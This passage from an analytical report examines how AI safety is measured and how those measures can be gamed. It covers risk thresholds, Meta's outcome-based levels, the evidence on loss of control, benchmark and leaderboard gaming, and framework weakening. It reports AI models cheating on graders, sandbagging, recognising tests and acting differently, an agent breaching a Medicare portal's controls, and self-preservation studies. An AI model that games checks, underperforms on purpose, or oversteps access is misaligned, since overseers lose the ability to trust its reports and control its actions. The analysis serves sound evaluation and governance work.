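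Regulators could reduce this problem by asking developers to report the number of runs reviewed and an estimated detection rate along with the incident count. A developer could estimate the rate by planting artificial breaches in its logs. If reviewers found 80 of 100 planted breaches and 40 real ones, the logs would contain about 50 real breaches, provided that the planted ones were as easy to find as the real ones.

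California's first official report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could show zero incidents despite the Medicare breach, because the breach isn't a critical safety incident under the law.

### Limits on probability and severity

A developer can apply a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, without waiting for incidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

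Other industries set numerical thresholds of this kind. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Industries that use two thresholds often require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

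By the 3/n rule, testing the aviation limit on whole aircraft would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers can estimate the rate from far less data by combining the failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the combined rate is one in a billion. About 3,000 failure-free hours would be enough to support each system's rate.

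AI developers can't easily copy this method. They lack long records of how often each safeguard fails, and the safeguards may not fail independently. A prompt that works against a model may also work against a monitor built from the same model. Attackers also look for a combination of inputs that defeats every safeguard at once.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The developer relies primarily on the resulting capability threshold when it decides whether to release a model. A direct risk estimate may inform that decision but should not settle it alone.

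A simplified example shows how the conversion works. Suppose a society will accept at most one additional biological attack in 1,000 years because of a model. Suppose also that two groups a year try to make a weapon, and that a group that succeeds has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying out an attack. If the model raises each group's chance of making the weapon by u, then

additional attacks per year = 2 × u × 0.1

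This stays below 0.001 only if u is below 0.005 (half a percentage point). The laboratory trial of 2025 could not have shown that a model met this limit, because its 95 per cent interval for the gain in completing the core tasks extended to 6.9 percentage points. If only one group tried every five years, the limit on u would be ten times as high, at 5 percentage points. The capability threshold therefore cannot be more reliable than the guess about how many groups will try.

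This dependence is a weakness, but thresholds set without a risk model have the same weakness in a less visible form. Someone who decides that a certain level of help with weapons is too much has implicitly guessed how often people would use it and what would follow. Writing the guess down lets others challenge it. Koessler and colleagues add that limits expressed in the same units, such as expected deaths, would let a developer treat cyber and biological risks consistently. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk a new model poses is acceptable.

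Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the developer still has a reason to produce a low estimate. It could assume fewer attackers or a better police response, and outsiders would have little data to refute those assumptions. Choosing the limit also means weighing harms against benefits on behalf of everyone affected. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers for this.

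A limit on the risk each model adds can let the total risk grow, as can updating the baseline every year when measuring uplift. If the limit is 0.1 percentage points a year and ten successive models each add 0.09, every model passes while the total rises by 0.9 points. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep", but warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

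### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 successor to its Frontier AI Framework, starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but does not estimate how likely they are. Each outcome must meet four criteria: there is a plausible path to it that testers can simulate; its effects would be devastating and large in scale; existing tools without general-purpose AI could not bring it about in the same way; and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

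For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios and tests how far a model could contribute to them before safeguards are in place. The result determines the model's level:

| Level | What the model could do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Meta may deploy it |
| High | Could substantially contribute to a scenario if deployed | Meta may deploy it only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
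| Critical | Could substantially contribute during development, or could uniquely enable a scenario if deployed, with a risk that safeguards cannot reduce in the planned deployment | Meta may also continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

One cyber outcome that Meta lists is the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, resulting in "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". In the threat scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws much faster or at much lower cost than a team of experts, who would need a month or more to find them. As with other outcome-based thresholds, testers can measure the ability but not the outcome, so in practice Meta's threshold limits a capability, as OpenAI's Critical cyber level does.

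Meta argues that this keeps its framework stable, because the disasters it wants to prevent change less than its models' abilities. The list can also direct testers away from abilities that sound alarming but lead to no serious harm. However, a scenario that nobody could carry out in practice would still restrict a model, and a very probable harm could fall outside the framework because it develops gradually or people can partly repair it. Meta handles such harms through other safety processes.

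Meta's outcomes for loss of control are early warnings, further from actual harm. They are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation. Meta chose these failures because it can identify and test them, and it assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm.

### Where numerical estimates come from

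OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not specify a numerical acceptable probability in their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that estimates of risk from frontier AI were more qualitative than those in fields such as nuclear engineering. When developers did use numbers, they often got them by consulting experts rather than from historical data.

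Expert forecasts can be far off, as they were for the laboratory trial. If a risk model had used the experts' predicted completion rate for novices using AI models, its estimate for that step would have been about five times too high, and no later step in the calculation would have revealed the mistake.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues published a burden index for bad answers to teenagers, a numerical estimate based on test results and usage figures. This harm is easier to estimate than harm from a biological attack because the failures are common enough to measure and many people use the services.

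A verbal estimate can hide the same uncertainty. Anthropic claimed that the risk from automated AI research was very low, and METR found that the claim lacked support. A numerical estimate would have let readers compare the claim with a limit, though it would not have supplied that support.

### The evidence on loss of control

The risk of loss of control is especially difficult to estimate because the studies that could supply the inputs often do not measure what they are meant to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Some studies covered several properties, so the review contains 25 ratings. For each rating, three of the reviewers independently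 scored three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote.

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct (does the test measure the property?) | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content (does it cover the whole property?) | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External (would the result hold in real use?) | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Only 7 of the 25 ratings were "reasonable" on the basic question of whether a test measured the right property. As evidence of agency, the ability to act independently towards goals, the study by Kwa and colleagues that introduced METR's time horizon received "caution" on all three questions. Completing programming tasks without help may be a step towards dangerous autonomy, but the study did not test that link.

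Studies of self-preservation show the problems most clearly. In one, researchers placed models in crises where a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. A model that chose the act might have been trying to survive, or might only have been solving the problem it was given. Studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, face a different difficulty. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have inferred that it is being tested, or may simply remember the text from training.

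Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious flaws, not that the probability is low. They also decline to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody has validated a model of how the properties interact. Anyone who estimates the probability of loss of control must therefore rely heavily on judgement.

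The ratings are partly subjective. The conclusion on situational awareness, "weakly implausible", could become "highly implausible" under stricter scoring or "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. Uuk and colleagues also favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking positive results. They covered only models available up to mid-2025.

Even better experiments may not be realistic enough for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and copy itself would risk letting it do so. Incidents can provide some evidence from real conditions. The Medicare agent got past the controls of a real government system, which no simulated test could have established. But this was one event among the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed, and nobody had set up the conditions to find out why the agent did it.

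## How the definitions compare, and how each can be gamed

The nine measures sit at different points on the chain from inputs to end outcomes, and different decisions depend on them.

| Measure | Point on the chain | What testers count | Criterion that rests on it | When the figure is known | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Input | Operations used in training | Legal duties above 10²⁵ (EU) or 10²⁶ (three American states) | Before training ends | Distil a larger model, or count fewer activities |
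| Refusal score | Output | Share of harmful requests refused | No fixed limit; supports claims that a model is safe | Around release | Train on the benchmark's requests |
| Attack success rate | Output | Share of harmful goals an attacker achieves | xAI's 2025 limit of 1 answer in 20, absent from its 2026 rules | Around release | Allow few attempts |
| Time horizon | Output | Length of task completed half the time | METR's judgements about automated AI research and escape from control | Around release | Elicit the model's abilities weakly |
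| Cheating rate | Output | Share of runs with a forbidden shortcut | No fixed limit; guides buyers | Around release | Train the model in ways that hide cheating |
| Written capability threshold | Output | Whether test results fit a description | OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | Before release | Read the words narrowly, or rewrite them |
| Uplift | Intermediate outcome | Difference in people's success with and without the model | Biological thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 | Often months after release | Give the comparison group strong tools |
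| Speed-up of AI research | Intermediate outcome | Pace of progress compared with the pace without AI | Anthropic's sustained doubling | Months after the pace changes | Assume fast progress without AI |
| Incidents and estimated risk | End outcome | Harmful events, or their likelihood and severity | Reporting duties and risk thresholds | Counts after the harm, estimates before release | Avoid looking, or assume few attackers |

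### Early figures and late ones

We would expect measures near the end outcome to be more closely tied to harm than measures near the input, but to come later and be harder to check. The cases support the first expectation better than the other two.

The further along the chain a result is, the later it can be observed. A developer knows its training compute before training ends, but can count injuries only after people have been hurt. Risk estimates also concern the final outcome, but a developer can make them before release by assuming what it cannot yet observe, such as the number of groups that will attempt an attack.

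Outsiders' ability to check a figure depends more on who holds the records than on the figure's place in the chain. Compute is easy to verify in principle, but most of the closed systems in Costa's sample had no public estimate of it. A refusal score comes later in the chain, but anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the benchmark, if the benchmark is public. Incidents can be as hard to check as compute. For example, the Australian government did not notice the breach of its own Medicare portal.

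Measures closer to harm also tend to be less precise. The EU lets providers estimate compute to within 30 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, under METR's standard scoring, ran from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of 8. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the interval for the main uplift ratio was 11 times the lower end. The comparison is rough because the compute margin is a legal tolerance and the other two are statistical intervals. But the trend extends beyond these examples because harmful successes are rare and people's results vary more than compute calculations do.

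In most rows of the table, a careless test makes a model look safe. Using blunt requests raises the refusal score, making only a few attempts lowers the attack success rate, and a small trial shows no significant uplift. A developer can therefore get a reassuring figure through lack of effort, without being dishonest.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. The variants often occur together but call for different precautions.

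In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Cheating rates have the same weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gray Swan's tracker, but its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, so a buyer who picks the leader is partly selecting for luck. More runs would reduce the problem.

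The extremal variant occurs when a proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. METR's time horizon has a similar limit at about 16 hours, beyond which the suite has too few long tasks to measure a model's horizon. Fixing this requires a better instrument, since more runs of the same tasks would not help. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt.

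In the causal variant, somebody changes the proxy without affecting the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, training a model on a benchmark's own requests raises its refusal score but does not make it safer. A developer who sincerely wants a safe model can still make this mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a related case in which informative answers tend to be longer. A system that scores answers may then learn to favour length, so selecting by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

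In the adversarial variant, a second party has goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, if a law applies only above a threshold of training compute, a developer can stay below it by distilling a larger model. Counting the same operations more accurately would not prevent this.

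### The best of 100 candidates

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let M be a candidate's score, G its true quality and ξ the error, so that

M = G + ξ

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the top scorer's expected true quality is only about 1.8.

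| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Selection still works here, because the winner is far better than a typical candidate, whose quality is 0. But taking the winning score at face value overestimates the winner's quality, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Someone who knows how noisy the test is can correct for this, in this case by halving the score.

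The result is less benign if the noise is not normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect for normal errors. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very high quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. A benchmark may have errors of this kind if a model can get full marks without doing the work. A weak model that did this would rank above a strong one that did the work, and halving its score would not correct the ranking.

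### What developers can select and rewrite

Developers can game Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, by choosing which scores to publish. Users compare answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical model turns their votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test several private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 of them in one month before it released Llama 4.

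Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from this practice. They report about 100 points for the best of 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for the best of 20 in the main text. Testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum, so the two figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

Their live experiment is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points above their average by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

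Part of that second gap may be real, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the better of two versions. The published score misleads to the extent that it includes luck, or if the company releases a different version from the one that users judged. Singh and colleagues report that the Arena did not guarantee that the two versions were the same. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed Cohere's model to users less often than commercial rivals. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view of the rivals.

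The Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but a developer could also test ten versions of a model on a refusal benchmark and publish only the best result. Readers would have no way to know about the other nine.

Developers also write the criteria they use to judge their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

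| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries have had decades to develop these practices. The last column is fairer to the companies. A framework that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so most companies could promise much more than they do by adopting commitments others have already made. The scores measure the companies' written commitments, not their practices. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, ranked third.

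Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both weakened some commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rate of 2020 to 2024. The revised version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, so the company has more freedom to decide whether its model meets the threshold.

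In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers and classed 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) as weakenings, removals or moves to another document. This share excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48 per cent, so by a simple count the frameworks did not become weaker overall. However, a count cannot settle whether they became weaker, because a new promise to publish a summary does not make up for a lost promise to pause.

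Companies often left these changes out of their own accounts of a revision. For 64 per cent of the changes in revisions that came with an account, the account did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, it did not even mention the type of commitment. By the first, stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The coding involves judgement. Zhu designed the rules, only language models checked how they were applied, and two of those models agreed poorly with Zhu on whether an account fully or only partly disclosed a change. Their own coding still gave similar overall rates.

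### What models can exploit

A model can get a high score by attacking the grader. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100 or nearly 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on the seventh and 73 per cent on the eighth.

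The researchers designed this agent to cheat, so its scores show what the benchmarks allow, not how often ordinary models cheat. But ordinary models do sometimes cheat when given the chance. Buntz cites METR's finding that the model cheated in up to 100 per cent of runs on certain machine-learning tasks where it could see the scoring program.

Benchmark scores can also be wrong when nobody is trying to game them. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. According to *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, more than half of such benchmarks contain implementation flaws. Flaws can also make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more serious error in a test of dangerous abilities. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes a grader that relied on outdated versions of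 websites and marked correct actions as wrong, which lowered measured performance by 28 percentage points.

A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured cheating rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 per cent, while the rate in real use is 20 per cent. A newer version that recognises 90 per cent of tests would score 3.8 per cent without behaving any better in use. Similarly, capability tests understate what a model can do if it deliberately does badly on them.

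It is much harder to establish whether models do this. CheatBench's figures on voiced suspicion are ambiguous, and GPT-6 Astra underperformed when instructed to, which shows that it can but not that it is inclined to. Models can also suspect something without writing it down. Comparing test results with records of real use would avoid relying on what the model writes, but the tasks in both would need to be similar.

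### What evaluators and regulators find easy to count

People who design tests and rules can also give a misleading view of a model, even with no wish to flatter it, by choosing to measure what is easy to count. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks using the EU AI Act's classification of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to state false things as fact and 31.2 per cent concerned reliable performance. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A regulator who relied on published scores would therefore learn nothing about loss of control, although developers and government institutes also run private tests on some of these topics.

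Designers understandably prefer convenient tests. A program can instantly compare a factual answer with a stored one, whereas a test of self-replication needs a secure network and somebody to decide what counts as success. Omissions do less damage if the designers state them, but Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34 per cent) came with an explicit statement of which risks they left out.

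Evaluators also neglect checks that could expose flaws in their own work. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters when most answers get the same verdict. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of them. Caban chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the share may not hold across the field.

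Legislators are also tempted to choose what is easy to measure. Compute thresholds use a figure that developers already have, and California's definition of an incident relies mostly on deaths and injuries, which are easier to establish than near misses. These choices are defensible in a law that courts must apply, but they become a problem when people treat falling below the compute threshold, or going a year without a reportable incident, as evidence of safety.

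### Remedies and their costs

Private test sets prevent developers from training on the questions, but outsiders cannot judge whether those questions measure the right thing. The questions may not stay secret, either. Singh and colleagues note that a company that runs its own model for the Arena can collect every prompt the Arena sends to it. A tester who sends secret questions to a developer's servers also reveals them, unless the developer agrees not to keep them. Keeping a test set private may therefore require new questions for each round.

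Rules fixed in advance limit what developers can select. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. If all variants were equally good, luck would lift the best score by about 2.0 standard deviations of the measurement error with 27 variants, but only about 0.85 with three. The cap alone would remove more than half of the gain, and publishing all the scores would let readers correct for the rest. Companies would lose some privacy before a release, which Singh and colleagues accept they have a legitimate interest in keeping.

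Safety frameworks apply the same idea through what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which the developer takes a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. The drawback is rigidity. A threshold may turn out to be badly chosen, so companies need a way to revise it that does not let them avoid their commitments.

California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their framework. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a list of every changed commitment and the direction of each change would be most useful, and that neither requires one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues praise the company for explaining why at length.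 Yet Zhu counted 86 changes in that revision and found that, under the stricter test, Anthropic failed to identify 58 of them in its account. A marked-up copy of the text shows every edit and takes almost no effort to produce, although readers still have to work out which edits matter.

Using several measures at different points on the chain makes it harder to game them all, since distilling a model to reduce its compute does not lower its attack success rate. But someone has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose nine independent tests each raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models and detect 80 per cent of dangerous ones. If one alarm is enough to trigger precautions, 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37 per cent of safe models will face them. If all nine tests must agree, only 0.8⁹ = 13 per cent of dangerous models will. Real tests are not independent, which makes both results less extreme, but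 someone must still choose a rule. A developer that can choose it after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the outcome it prefers.

Independent testers have less reason to want a reassuring figure, but they depend on the developer for access and may have to let it review or redact what they publish, as METR did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Reviews can also be narrow. Anthropic's framework at the time provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had run its tests without assessing the quality of those tests.

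Reading transcripts is one of the few ways to find out how a model got its score, but it is laborious. AISI's cheating study covered 2,375 runs, which would take a person about 790 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read at 20 minutes each. AISI therefore used a language model to read every run, which reintroduces the errors of a model judge. People can reduce the work by reading only the runs the judge flagged and a random sample, which is needed to find what the judge missed. Transcripts also become less informative if training teaches models to hide their intentions.

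Tests become less useful as models learn them or reach the top score. According to Buntz, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, after an audit found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole set was probably lower. Dropping a flawed test is easy to justify, but scores on its successor cannot extend the old trend, as METR's change of task suite showed. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running a few models on both versions. This takes extra computing time and has to happen while the old test can still distinguish those models.
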